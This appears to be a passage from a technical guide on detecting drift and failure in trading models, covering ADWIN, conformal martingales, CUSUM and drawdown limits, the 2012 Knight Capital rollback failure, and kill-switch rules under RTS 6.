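ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs no fixed reference period. It keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1, splits it into an older and a newer part in many different places, and compares the two averages. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the threshold for an alarm:

difference > √(ln(4W ÷ δ) ÷ (2m))

W is the number of values in the window, δ sets the tolerance for false alarms, and 1/m is 1 ÷ (size of the older part) + 1 ÷ (size of the newer part). After an alarm, ADWIN discards everything before the split (Wang et al., 2025, *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression*).

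With 1,000 values in each part and δ at 0.002, the averages must differ by more than 12 percentage points. This threshold is low enough to detect a rise in rejected orders from 1% to 20%, but far too high for most forecasting models. A model that has lost all its skill may have dropped only from 52% correct to 50%, and detecting that drop would take about 48,000 forecasts in each part.

Tests of ADWIN on other kinds of data have given conflicting results. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026), it ranked highest at finding true changes but was more prone to false alarms than some other detectors. In *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a study of computer workload forecasts, it did not trigger in any of four drift scenarios at any of three settings, and updating the model on a fixed schedule worked better. A firm should therefore test a detector on its own past data, with known faults added, before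 relying on it.

A conformal test martingale applies the betting idea from the A/B comparison to the question of whether the data have changed. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, give each observation a score, such as the outcome minus the forecast. They then calculate p, roughly the share of scores so far that are lower. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and an imaginary bettor wagers that it isn't:

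new wealth = old wealth × (1 + ε × (p − 0.5))

The bettor gains from high scores when ε is 1 and from low scores when ε is −1. With ε at 1, a p of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a p of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. The method divides the starting $1 between these two bets and a reserve that doesn't bet, then moves a little money among them at each step. If the firm raises an alarm when the total reaches $100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

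Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then applied them to red ones. An alarm based on forecast errors typically went off after 55 to 156 red wines, depending on the model. An alarm based on the distance from the nearest training example typically went off after 29. The distance-based alarm needs no labels, but it also reacts to input changes that don't harm the forecasts.

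The bettor slowly loses money while nothing changes, and must win it back before it can raise an alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the detection delay can therefore grow in proportion to the time before the change. The paper's version starts a new bet at every observation. In one simulation, it detected the changes that came latest about 350 times faster.

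The bigger obstacle in trading is that the 1% guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the observations is equally likely. Volatile days cluster, so an alarm may mean only that a turbulent week followed a calm one. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the test can also miss a drastic change, because p can stay evenly spread, in which case no bet gains. A model that keeps learning as it trades adds another complication, because its scores change with its weights.

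### When there are too many alarms

A firm that tests 300 features a day at the 5% level should expect 15 false alarms a day. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The chance of any false alarm on a given day is then at most 5%, but each test needs about 2.7 times as many observations to detect the same shift.

Singh writes that this correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the study's tables show the same number with and without it. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, both versions raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30, although even a single test at the 5% level should raise them on an average of 1.5 days in 30. The supposedly uncorrected version may therefore have included a correction.

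Correlated features cause a different problem because they can trigger alarms together. Suppose 200 of the 300 features are variations on recent price moves. If market volatility doubles and so does the standard deviation of a normally distributed feature, its PSI is about 0.49 with ten bins, roughly twice the threshold for a substantial change. All 200 features may then trigger alarms at once, and correcting for chance won't prevent this because the change is real.

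The firm can divide these features by recent volatility before testing them, or compare today with past days of similar volatility. Either way, it should keep a separate alarm for volatility, in case the market becomes more volatile than it ever was in the training data.

The firm can also group alarms that probably share a cause. If 180 alarms arrive within ten minutes and all the features come from one data supplier, the firm should open a single incident and check that supplier. If the alarms involve every supplier but only volatility features, the market is more likely to be the cause. If they all concern one share, the cause may be a stock split or a takeover announcement. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) similarly measures how many episodes of drift a detector finds, and warns that frequent false alarms lead to needless updates and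 a loss of trust.

Within each group, the number of orders affected is a better guide to urgency than the size of the statistic. A PSI of 0.5 on a feature with almost no weight in the model can wait until the evening, but a missing price for a share the firm is trading needs attention right away.

### Can a model's own uncertainty reveal a change?

A firm might hope to replace hundreds of feature tests with a single measure, the model's average uncertainty about its predictions. Sanderink tested this on a model that ranked up to 100 AI-linked American shares by their expected returns over the next 20 trading days. A second model, trained on past errors, estimated how wrong each share's rank would be.

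The second model worked modestly for individual shares, with a correlation of about 0.19 between predicted and actual errors. Its daily average was almost useless for finding days when the whole ranking failed, with an AUROC of 0.55 over 1,865 days (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

Sanderink's proof, mentioned earlier for inputs that stay the same, also limits what such a method can do when they change. Suppose the market is equally likely to be in one of two conditions, and a detector sees only the uncertainty scores. Then:

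best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + δ) ÷ 2

Here δ measures how much the joint distribution of all the inputs differs between the two conditions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Each score is a fixed function of the inputs, so the scores can't differ more than the inputs do. If δ is 0.1, no detector can exceed 55%. The limit also applies to the spread of the scores, to disagreement between two fixed models and to any other calculation that uses only inputs.

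Adding more shares doesn't get around the limit, and because the scores are correlated, it doesn't even reduce the noise much.

Sanderink also tried the method on batches of 10,000 photographs. The average score identified high-error batches at 0.955 when the photographs were blurred or otherwise distorted, and at exactly 0.5 when only their labels changed. The second result was guaranteed because the scores never depend on the labels, so it illustrates the theorem without adding evidence for it.

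In real markets, inputs often change at the same time as the relation being predicted. In the first five months of 2024, the daily average scored 0.75, though on only 84 days. A separate measure of drift in features, forecasts and correlations gave some warning of poor rankings ten days ahead, scoring 0.65 on the data used for development but only 0.57 on later data.

Examining a model's internal states may not help either. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, tried to identify rising, falling and sideways markets from the internal states of a neural network trained on 50 large American shares. An early version achieved a perfect score of 1.00, but the network's inputs included three features that also defined the market labels, and it had been trained on those labels. With both removed and other controls added,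 the score fell to 0.40. Logistic regression on the raw inputs reached 0.44, and the same method applied to an untrained network reached 0.36.

### A monitoring log from spring 2026

Sanderink also describes how such alarms behaved in a paper-trading system in March and April 2026. The system called for a review when any feature's PSI passed 0.20 and treated 0.50 as critical. It also calculated a "trust" score, mostly from how well recent rankings had matched later returns. A trust score below 0.30 for two weeks triggered an alert, and the research version of the system would have stopped trading below 0.20.

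On 13 March, the PSI was 1.93 for recent volatility and 1.85 for trading volume. The system replaced its model on 30 March, after these alarms and a quarter in which its rankings tended to be the wrong way round. A broad tariff announcement followed on 2 April. In the week of 6 April, the correlation between the ranking and actual returns was −0.60, but the trust score was still 0.33 because it updates only as outcomes arrive. By 13 April, the trust score had fallen to 0.25, the highest PSI was 0.65, and the system had automatically cut its positions to about 15% of normal size. The trust score never fell below 0.20.

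The alarms worked as designed, but the log is weak evidence that they are useful. The PSI was already far above the critical level three weeks before the tariff announcement, so it did not forecast that shock. Positions were cut only after a very bad week. Software faults also caused problems: a bug left two features blank, the system's records stopped matching the broker's, and the list of shares included companies that had left the market or were about to.

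The log covers four weekly signals and one market shock. Sanderink calls it illustrative and draws no conclusion from it about profits or the accuracy of the alarms. Over about 15 trading days, the simulated portfolio lost 13.7% while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.1%, but Sanderink considers that too little data to judge the strategy.

### Harmless drift and invisible failure

Even a perfect detector of data drift would raise alarms about harmless changes and miss any concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Suppose a model predicts each company's share return over the next month from the latest change in analysts' profit forecasts. It predicts 20 basis points of return for each 1% increase in the profit forecast, and the changes normally have a standard deviation of 2%.

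In a turbulent quarter, the standard deviation doubles to 4%. The PSI is again about 0.49, but each 1% upgrade still precedes an average return of 20 basis points, so the forecasts are as accurate as before. Retraining on that quarter alone would replace a good estimate with a noisier one.

In another quarter, the standard deviation stays at 2% and the PSI is close to zero, so no test of this input would raise an alarm. But other traders now buy before the upgrades appear and push prices too high, so each 1% upgrade precedes a fall of 10 basis points. For a company with a 2% upgrade, the model forecasts a gain of 40 basis points, but the average result is a loss of 20. If the firm buys such shares and sells short those with 2% downgrades, it expects to earn 80 basis points across the two positions and instead loses 40.

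Sanderink's results suggest that volatility alarms have the same weakness. In the first half of 2023, the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, averaged the 97th percentile of its past year by the paper's measure, and the ranking worked well. From March to July 2024 it averaged the 95th percentile, and the ranking failed. The 2023 figure is surprising, because the VIX was mostly falling then. If both figures are right, a volatility alarm that stopped the model in 2024 would also have stopped it in 2023, when it was working well.

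## Detecting a loss of forecasting skill or profit

When a model's inputs look normal but its forecasts have stopped working, a firm can detect the failure only by scoring the forecasts against what happened or by looking at its profits. Either can get worse through bad luck alone, so the firm also needs to know how much bad luck to expect.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual score for a model that outputs probabilities is log loss, which Dutta used in the shadow trials. This score depends on the market as well as the model. If a price is equally likely to rise, fall or stay within a narrow band, a forecaster with no skill has an average loss of 1.099. If the market then goes quiet and the price stays in the band 80% of the time, a forecaster that only repeats the new frequencies has an average loss of 0.639. The firm should therefore track the gap between the model's loss and that of a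 simple forecast based on recent frequencies.

For a model that compares stocks, firms often use the rank correlation between forecasts and later returns:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

If a model ranks five stocks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their returns rank them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the squared rank differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 0.8. Real values are far lower. In Sanderink's study of a model of AI-linked shares, the median rank correlation was 0.091 from 2016 to 2023 and 0.017 from January 2024 to February 2025.

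Rank correlation ignores the size of the forecasts, so the firm also needs to check calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time and returns average 8 basis points when the forecast is 8. Suppose a retrained model doubles every forecast. The rank correlation stays the same because the order of the stocks does, but a stock with a forecast of 8 basis points now returns only 4 on average. If trading costs 5, the firm loses money on it. A regression of returns on forecasts would reveal the problem, because its slope would be 0.5 instead of 1.

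A forecast score can also fall while profits hold up. In the 14 months when the median rank correlation was only 0.017, Sanderink's simulated portfolio still had a Sharpe ratio of 2.34. The portfolio held only the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked stocks, while the rank correlation covered all of the roughly 98 stocks. A firm should therefore also compute a separate score for the forecasts that lead to trades.

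All these scores can be calculated only once outcomes are known. To shorten the wait for 20-day forecasts, Sanderink compared each ranking with returns over the first five days. A monitor using this early score detected 10 of 21 breakdowns that had no warning signs in the inputs, while one that waited for full outcomes detected 5. When both detected a breakdown, the early monitor typically did so 25 trading days sooner. However, the breakdowns came from the same years that Sanderink used to set the alarm threshold.

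### Where the profit came from

Profit attribution splits a profit or loss by cause. Suppose a firm owns $6 million of share A and $2 million of share B, and has sold short $2 million each of C and D. All four shares normally move one for one with the market, which rises 1%. Relative to the market, A falls 0.5%, B rises 1.0%, C falls 0.4% and D falls 0.5%.

| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
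| Market exposure | Net position of $4 million × 1% | $40,000 |
| Forecast skill | Profit relative to the market if all four positions were $3 million | $42,000 |
| Sizing | Actual profit relative to the market ($8,000) − $42,000 | −$34,000 |
| Execution cost | Prices obtained compared with prices at the decision | −$20,000 |
| Total | | $28,000 |

Without the rising market, the firm would have lost $12,000 that day instead of making a profit. Its forecasts were right about three of the four shares, but it had put half its money into the fourth. If this pattern continued for months, retraining the forecasting model would not help, because the faults are in sizing and execution.

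The return attributed to skill depends on which common movements the firm removes first. This return is usually called alpha, which Zhu and Cai define as the return that a stated risk model leaves unexplained. In Sanderink's simulation, adding a factor for AI-linked shares to a standard risk model cut the estimated alpha from 87% a year to 78%. Both figures are probably inflated, because Sanderink applied a single list of AI companies, drawn up later, to the whole history.

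### The CUSUM test

A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence that a strategy has failed and resets to zero when the evidence points the other way. The firm first states the average daily profit of the healthy strategy and the average it would expect after a failure, here zero. Each day it then updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + half the healthy average − today's profit)

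Suppose a strategy's daily profit has a standard deviation of $400,000 and its annual Sharpe ratio is 2 when healthy, so it earns about $50,400 a day on average. Each day, the firm takes half that average, $25,200, subtracts the day's profit, and adds the result to a running total, which it sets to zero whenever it would turn negative. The firm raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold. If the total starts at zero and the strategy loses $200,000, the total rises to $225,200. A gain of $100,000 the next day lowers it to $150,400, and a gain of $300,000 the day after returns it to zero.

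*Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) explains that a CUSUM that runs long enough is almost certain to raise a false alarm eventually. The firm therefore chooses how often it will accept one. Let d be the fall in average daily profit divided by the daily standard deviation, and let h be the threshold on a scale where the dollar total is multiplied by d and divided by the daily standard deviation. If profits follow a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, then in trading days:

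average time to a false alarm = (e^h − h − 1) ÷ (d² ÷ 2)

average delay after a failure = (h − 1 + e^−h) ÷ (d² ÷ 2)

If the annual Sharpe ratio falls from 2 to zero, d is 2 ÷ √252, or 0.126. For one false alarm every ten years (2,520 trading days), h must be about 3.19, which is $10.1 million in this example. The average delay is then about 280 trading days, during which the firm misses about $14 million of expected profit. Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay.

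| Average time between false alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 92 trading days |
| 3 years | 168 trading days |
| 10 years | 280 trading days |
| 50 years | 462 trading days |

A firm with 50 such strategies and a ten-year interval for each should expect about five false alarms a year.

Another test of the same profits would not detect the failure much sooner. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains that when the distributions before and after the change are both known, no test with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. The delay formula gives that worst case, in which the total is at zero when the strategy fails. If recent losses have already raised the total, the alarm comes sooner.

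The formulas also assume that daily profits are independent and normally distributed with constant volatility. In practice volatility changes over time, so the firm should divide each day's profit by a recent estimate of volatility before adding it to the total. The formulas assume, too, that the strategy fails suddenly and completely. If its Sharpe ratio only halves, from 2 to 1, the same test takes about 640 trading days on average to detect the decline. If the ratio drops to −2, the test takes about 120.

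Gradual decay is also hard to catch, because the total does not tend to rise until average profit has fallen by more than half. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) retrained a forecasting model every week and found that its backtested Sharpe ratio declined gradually, with no sudden drop when the model became public.

Overestimating the healthy average causes false alarms. If the strategy's true Sharpe ratio was always 1 but the firm believed it was 2, the test will raise an alarm after about 640 trading days. This is a realistic risk for a firm that takes the average from a backtest. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) found that strategies' average annual volatility-adjusted return fell from 4.1% before launch to 1.0% in the first year afterwards, a larger drop than chance could explain.

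### Why fast strategies reveal a failure sooner

The delay depends mostly on d. With one false alarm every ten years, a fall in a strategy's Sharpe ratio from 1 to zero takes about 610 trading days to detect. A fall to zero from 6, a ratio some market makers may reach, takes about 59 days.

Forecast scores can be much faster than profits if there are many of them. Suppose a model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.02 with the outcomes. With n independent outcomes a day, the daily score has:

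d ≈ 0.02 × √n

| Independent outcomes a day | d | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 610 trading days |
| 100 | 0.2 | 150 trading days |
| 2,500 | 1 | 12 trading days |

A high-frequency firm may have thousands of nearly independent outcomes a day, but an investment firm that scores 500 stocks doesn't, because the stocks move together and successive 20-day returns overlap. In Sanderink's development data, the average daily rank correlation was 0.39 times its standard deviation (d = 0.39). If the days were independent, a CUSUM would detect a complete loss of skill in about 57 trading days. But each day's value had a correlation of about 0.87 with the next. If that dependence fades at a steady rate, d is effectively about 0.10, and the delay is about 360 trading days plus the wait for outcomes. For a slow investment model, monitoring forecast scores may therefore detect a loss of skill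 no faster than monitoring profits.

Removing noise from profits shortens the delay even for a slow strategy. If half the variance of a strategy's profits comes from market moves that add nothing to its expected profit, subtracting the gains and losses from those moves raises its Sharpe ratio from 2 to 2.8 and cuts the delay from 280 trading days to about 180.

### Drawdown limits

Many firms use a simpler rule and stop a strategy after a given drawdown, the fall from the highest value it has reached. Under the same Brownian assumptions, if b is the limit in units of annual volatility and S is the annual Sharpe ratio:

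average years until a breach = (e^(2Sb) − 2Sb − 1) ÷ (2S²)

When S is zero, the average is b² years. For a strategy with an annual volatility of 10%, the limits below are drawdowns of 10%, 15% and 20%.

| True Sharpe ratio | Limit of 1 | Limit of 1.5 | Limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 years | 50 years | 370 years |
| 1 | 2.2 years | 8.0 years | 25 years |
| 0 | 1.0 year | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |

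A 10% limit stops a worthless strategy after a year on average, but it also stops a good strategy, with a Sharpe ratio of 1, after about two years. A 20% limit rarely stops the good strategy but takes four years to stop the worthless one.

A drawdown limit is a CUSUM designed to detect a change from steady profits to equally large losses. The halfway point between those two averages is zero, so the CUSUM's running total is the drawdown. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2, a limit of 1.11 times annual volatility gives one false alarm every ten years. This limit takes about 310 trading days to detect a fall in the Sharpe ratio to zero, compared with about 280 for the ordinary CUSUM. If the ratio falls to −2, the limit is faster, taking about 110 days instead of 120.

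Firms can easily set these limits too tight. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, calculated how deep and how long the current drawdown of a ten-year-old strategy should be. The levels with only a 5% chance of being exceeded are approximately:

depth = 1.50 ÷ Sharpe ratio, in units of annual volatility

length = 2.14 ÷ (Sharpe ratio)², in years

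For a Sharpe ratio of 2, these are 0.75 times annual volatility and about six months. But the 5% applies to a single date, and a firm that checks every day has many more chances of a false alarm. In simulations from *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026), half of all strategies with a Sharpe ratio of 2 had a drawdown of at least 0.84 times annual volatility at some point in three years. A firm that stopped every strategy at 0.75 would therefore stop most of the sound ones within three years.

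Rej and colleagues give three possible explanations for a breach: bad luck, an overestimated Sharpe ratio, or a model of returns that underestimates how often large drawdowns occur. Their test can't distinguish between the first two.

Some strategies, such as selling options, earn small gains most of the time and occasionally lose a lot. In Landolfi's simulations of such a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2, one run in ten had a three-year drawdown above 2.21 times annual volatility, compared with 1.28 times for normally distributed returns. Uncertainty about the Sharpe ratio matters for every kind of strategy. When Landolfi treated a ratio of 1 as an estimate from three years of data instead of a known value, the drawdown that one run in ten exceeded rose from 1.88 to 2.32 times annual volatility.

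Bailey and López de Prado studied how long investors should wait before a stop-out, the closure of a strategy that has breached its loss limit. Their "triple penance rule" follows from the level that a strategy's total profit has only a 5% chance of being below after t years:

5% level = S × t − 1.645 × √t

For a Sharpe ratio of 2, this level falls for 43 trading days, to a loss of 0.34 times annual volatility, and takes another 128 days to return to zero. The recovery takes three times as long as the fall for any positive Sharpe ratio, so a firm that allows a strategy only as much time to recover as it took to fall will stop many sound ones. Positive correlation between one day's profit and the next makes the losses deeper and longer. A correlation of 0.1 increases both the loss and the recovery time by about a fifth.

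### How long a record the firm needs

Bailey and López de Prado also calculated a minimum track record length, the number of returns that a measured Sharpe ratio needs before it is significantly above a chosen benchmark. At 95% confidence:

minimum length = 1 + (1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²) × (1.645 ÷ (SR − benchmark))²

If the returns are daily, SR and the benchmark are daily ratios. With normally distributed returns and a measured annual Sharpe ratio of 2, the firm needs 173 trading days to show that the true ratio is above zero, and 688 to show that it is above 1. If the returns are as skewed and heavy-tailed as in Landolfi's option-selling example, the firm needs 220 and 878 days respectively.

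The firm can also use the formula in reverse. If a strategy that should have a Sharpe ratio of 2 has earned nothing, the shortfall becomes significant after about 171 trading days. This is shorter than the 280 days for the CUSUM because the test assumes that the firm looks only once, on a date chosen in advance, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. Only about half of failed strategies would show a significant shortfall on that date. The calculation is invalid if the firm counts from the strategy's last peak, because that starting date makes the record look worst.

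### Watching how the model trades

A model that keeps learning can change how it trades before its profits or forecasts get worse. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose to detect this from the covariance between trading costs and order sizes, which measures how strongly the two move together. They tested the idea on a simulated program that trades less when costs are high:

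order size = other inputs − θ × cost, with a limit of 1.5 in either direction

After 300 of the 500 periods, θ jumped from 0.2 to 1.2, so the program reacted to costs six times as strongly as the approved version. Its orders stayed within the size limit, and the change may not have reduced its profits.

The simpler version of the monitor uses only the recorded costs and orders from the last 20 periods. The second version also reruns the program with different costs while keeping the other inputs fixed, which removes the noise they add. Both raise an alarm when the measure is four standard deviations above its earlier average. In the main example, the second version took 7 periods to raise an alarm and the simpler one took 55.

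Across 810 simulated runs with different settings, the rerunning version detected every change and the simpler one detected 99.9% of them. With the main settings, the average delay was 5.5 periods for the rerunning version and 16.3 for the simpler one. The rerunning version was in alarm for about 1% of the periods before the change. If a period is a day, that is two or three days of false alarms a year, so these short delays are not comparable with the CUSUM delays above.

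The detection rates come entirely from simulated data with one sudden change, and Aldridge and Krawciw did not validate the monitor on production data. In a harder simulation of payment fraud decisions, a related monitor detected 79% of the changes. An alarm shows only that the program's behaviour has changed, and the change might be an improvement. A firm that buys its model from a vendor may not be able to rerun it.

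### Responding to an alarm

Investigating first costs little if the pre-trade limits are working, and it may show that the model is not the problem.

| Finding | Sensible first response |
|---|---|
| A data or software fault | Stop the affected orders and repair the fault |
| Higher execution costs but normal forecast scores | Check order routing and trade smaller amounts |
| Weaker forecasts | Reduce positions and test a retrained candidate in shadow |
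| Lower profits with no clear cause | Reduce positions and keep measuring |
| A breached loss limit | Stop, then investigate |

Retraining can help if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed and the newest data already reflect the change. It can't restore a profit that rivals have competed away. The firm should keep its CUSUM running when it retrains. Resetting it every month would hide a slow decline, just as restarting a long A/B test every month would keep it from finishing.

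Reducing positions in proportion to the evidence that a strategy has failed can work better than trading at full size until a threshold and then stopping. Suppose the firm thinks an exchange's rule change had a 10% chance of making a strategy fail, and the results since then are nine times as likely if it failed as if it still works. Multiplying the initial 1 to 9 odds of failure by nine gives even odds, so the strategy has a 50% chance of still working.

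Now suppose the strategy earns an average of $20,000 a day at full size if it still works and nothing if it doesn't. The firm also counts a cost of $10,000 a day for risk and market impact at full size, which grows with the square of the position. With a chance p that the strategy works and a position that is a fraction s of full size:

expected value per day = $20,000 × p × s − $10,000 × s²

The best fraction is s = p.

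| Chance that the strategy works | Full size | Stop | Size in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $4,000 | $0 | $4,900 |
| 50% | $0 | $0 | $2,500 |
| 30% | −$4,000 | $0 | $900 |

Proportional sizing helps most when the firm is least certain, and the firm is usually uncertain after an alarm. With a smaller position, the firm also keeps getting real fills to learn from. But the calculation ignores the cost of changing positions, so switching between a few fixed sizes may work better than adjusting every day.

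The only trading evidence here suggests the opposite, though it is weak. Sanderink tested rules that reduced or stopped trading when recent forecast scores were poor. Over five months of 2024, the simulated Sharpe ratio was 1.65 with no rule, 0.93 with an on/off rule that also adjusted individual positions, and −0.34 when positions followed the score continuously. The continuous rule kept positions small during the recovery. Five months are far too few to rank the three, but over 90 months the on/off rule also had a lower ratio than no rule, 1.88 compared with 2.73. The forecasts were useful on 80% of the days when the on/off rule allowed trading, compared with 66% of all days, but the rule kept the portfolio out of the market almost half the time.

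A firm that cuts or stops a strategy also needs a rule for restoring it. An ordinary CUSUM total can rise far above the threshold and take a long time to fall back. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) caps the total, for example at twice the threshold, so the alarm ends soon after results recover.

Requiring proof before a restart can amount to closing the strategy for good. Bonacorsi (2026), in *Certified Alpha Capacity*, calculates how much evidence a firm needs if it wants at most a 5% chance of approving a worthless strategy and at least a 90% chance of approving a good one. With a constant Sharpe ratio:

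(annual Sharpe ratio)² × years ≥ 8.56

A ratio of 2 therefore requires 2.1 years. If the ratio starts at 2 and keeps halving, each halving must take at least three years, or the strategy will never produce enough evidence.

Allowing an early decision can leave much more time to profit from a strategy that will soon stop working. Suppose a strategy has a constant Sharpe ratio of 2 and will stop working after 2.17 years, just over the minimum. A single test at 2.14 years leaves an average of about six trading days to profit from it. By Bonacorsi's figures, adding a test halfway through raises the average to about 100 days with the same error rates.

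### When similar firms sell at the same time

Loss limits can set off a chain of forced selling like that of August 2007, because a fall in widely held shares breaches several firms' limits at once. In the earlier example of the square-root impact law, selling 1% of a stock's daily volume moved the price by 20 basis points. If ten firms each sell that much at the same time, the price moves by about 63 basis points, and each firm gets a worse price than it would have selling alone.

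Aldridge and Krawciw simulated two trading agents and found that the chance of a simultaneous drawdown rose from 39.2% in calm conditions to 79.3% under stress. This increase follows largely from their assumption that the agents share more of their risk under stress, so it illustrates the danger but isn't an estimate of its size.

Before selling, a firm can compare its losses with those of simple versions of common strategies, such as the one that Khandani and Lo used to study August 2007. If the firm's model and the simple strategies all start losing on the same day, forced selling by other firms is a more likely cause than a fault in the model. Cutting positions over several days then reduces the firm's market impact and lets it keep some of them in case prices rebound. But nobody knows when the selling will end, and lenders may force a heavily indebted firm to sell before then. A firm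 that borrows less has more time to find out whether its model has failed.

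## Stopping a model and rolling back an update

Rolling back a failed update to the last working version can increase a trading firm's losses if the system is still sending orders. Even if the rollback succeeds, the firm still holds the positions created by the failed version's trades.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital attempted a rollback during live trading in 2012, and the rollback spread the fault. The software that failed was an ordinary order router, not a learned model. Most of the known details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the agency's case against the firm.

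The router split customers' orders into pieces and sent them to exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which relied on a counter to stop when a customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was full.

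In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange retail-order scheme that would start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace a function called Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no flag that activated Power Peg. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on servers with the new code, but would still start Power Peg on servers with the old code.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The phased installation did not expose the mistake, probably because no orders for the new scheme arrived until the scheme began.

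| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 8:01 am | An internal system emailed staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. |
| 9:30 am | The market opened. Seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending pieces of orders that were already full. Senior staff saw large positions building up. |
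| 9:30 to about 10:15 am | Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At some point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started Power Peg too. |
| About 10:15 am | The orders stopped. |

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with long positions of $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of $3.15 billion in the other 74. It first put its loss at $440 million, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012), but the final figure was more than $460 million. A group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million, but customers kept sending it less business beyond the first few days after the failure, according to Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012).

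The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in about a second. But the limit could not block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from.

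In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (jrvarma.in), J. R. Varma considers the missing retest in 2005 the biggest failure. Varma also rejects the regulator's criticism that the router lacked its own checks. Other parts of the system had already checked the orders, and Varma compares repeating the checks to asking for a customer's password again in every routine. The comparison does not fit because the router multiplied the orders after those checks. Only a check on the router's output could have caught the fault, and comparing the shares ordered with the shares sent would have been enough.

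John Allspaw makes a stronger criticism in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*. The order lists broken rules, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The order does not explain why the technician believed all eight servers had the new code, or why staff thought removing that code would help. Allspaw points out that engineers naturally try the last working version when new code causes trouble.

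At Knight, however, removing the new code did not restore the last working system, because incoming orders still carried the flag, which had a different meaning in the old code. Rolling back a model update can fail in the same way, because weights, inputs and settings have to match, and a firm can restore some of them and forget the others. Staff also need to know when to disconnect a system whose behaviour they can't explain, and Knight had no procedure for this.

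### Stop new orders, then cancel the old ones

Article 12 of the European RTS 6 rules requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets them cancel one model's orders and leave the rest in place.

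A kill switch should first block new orders, at a point outside the model's own program, and then cancel those already at the exchange. If it only cancelled orders, a program stuck in a loop would immediately send new ones. If a supplier runs the algorithm, ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. ESMA also lists changes to kill switch logic among the reasons to consider testing again.

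Blocking all orders can create a new risk if it also stops hedges. Suppose a model buys shares and sells index futures to offset market moves. If the switch acts after the shares fill but before the futures trade, the firm has an unhedged position. The firm needs a separate way to send orders that reduce risk, with its own limits and a person in charge.

Next, the firm has to find out what it owns, because an order can fill while the cancellation is on its way to the exchange. Suppose the firm holds 2,000 shares and cancels an order to buy 3,000 more, but 1,200 of them fill first, so it now owns 3,200. If it assumes that none filled and sells 2,000, it still has 1,200 shares, and if it assumes that all of them filled and sells 5,000, it ends up 1,800 short. It should wait for the exchange or broker to confirm each cancellation and fill, because the fault may also have corrupted the firm's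 own records.

### Automatic and human triggers

Whether a person or an automatic trigger should stop a model depends on how fast the loss grows. Suppose a runaway fault happens once every five years and loses $2 million a minute. If a person takes five minutes to stop it, the delay costs $10 million, or an average of $2 million a year. An automatic trigger that acts within a second avoids nearly all of this loss. Even if it stops a healthy model ten times a year, at $20,000 each time, the false alarms cost only $200,000 a year.

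When a signal has slowly faded, it is better to investigate before stopping the model. If the model loses $50,000 a day, an hour of investigation costs about $7,700, which is less than the cost of one needless stop. People can also consider explanations that a simple trigger does not account for, such as forced selling by other firms.

Automatic triggers work best with quantities that have clear limits, such as order count, position size or the difference between shares ordered and shares sent. A trigger based on profit can stop a sound model when a faulty price feed shows a loss that never happened. RTS 6 requires one automatic stop, the repeated-execution throttle, which must disable the strategy until a designated staff member turns it back on.

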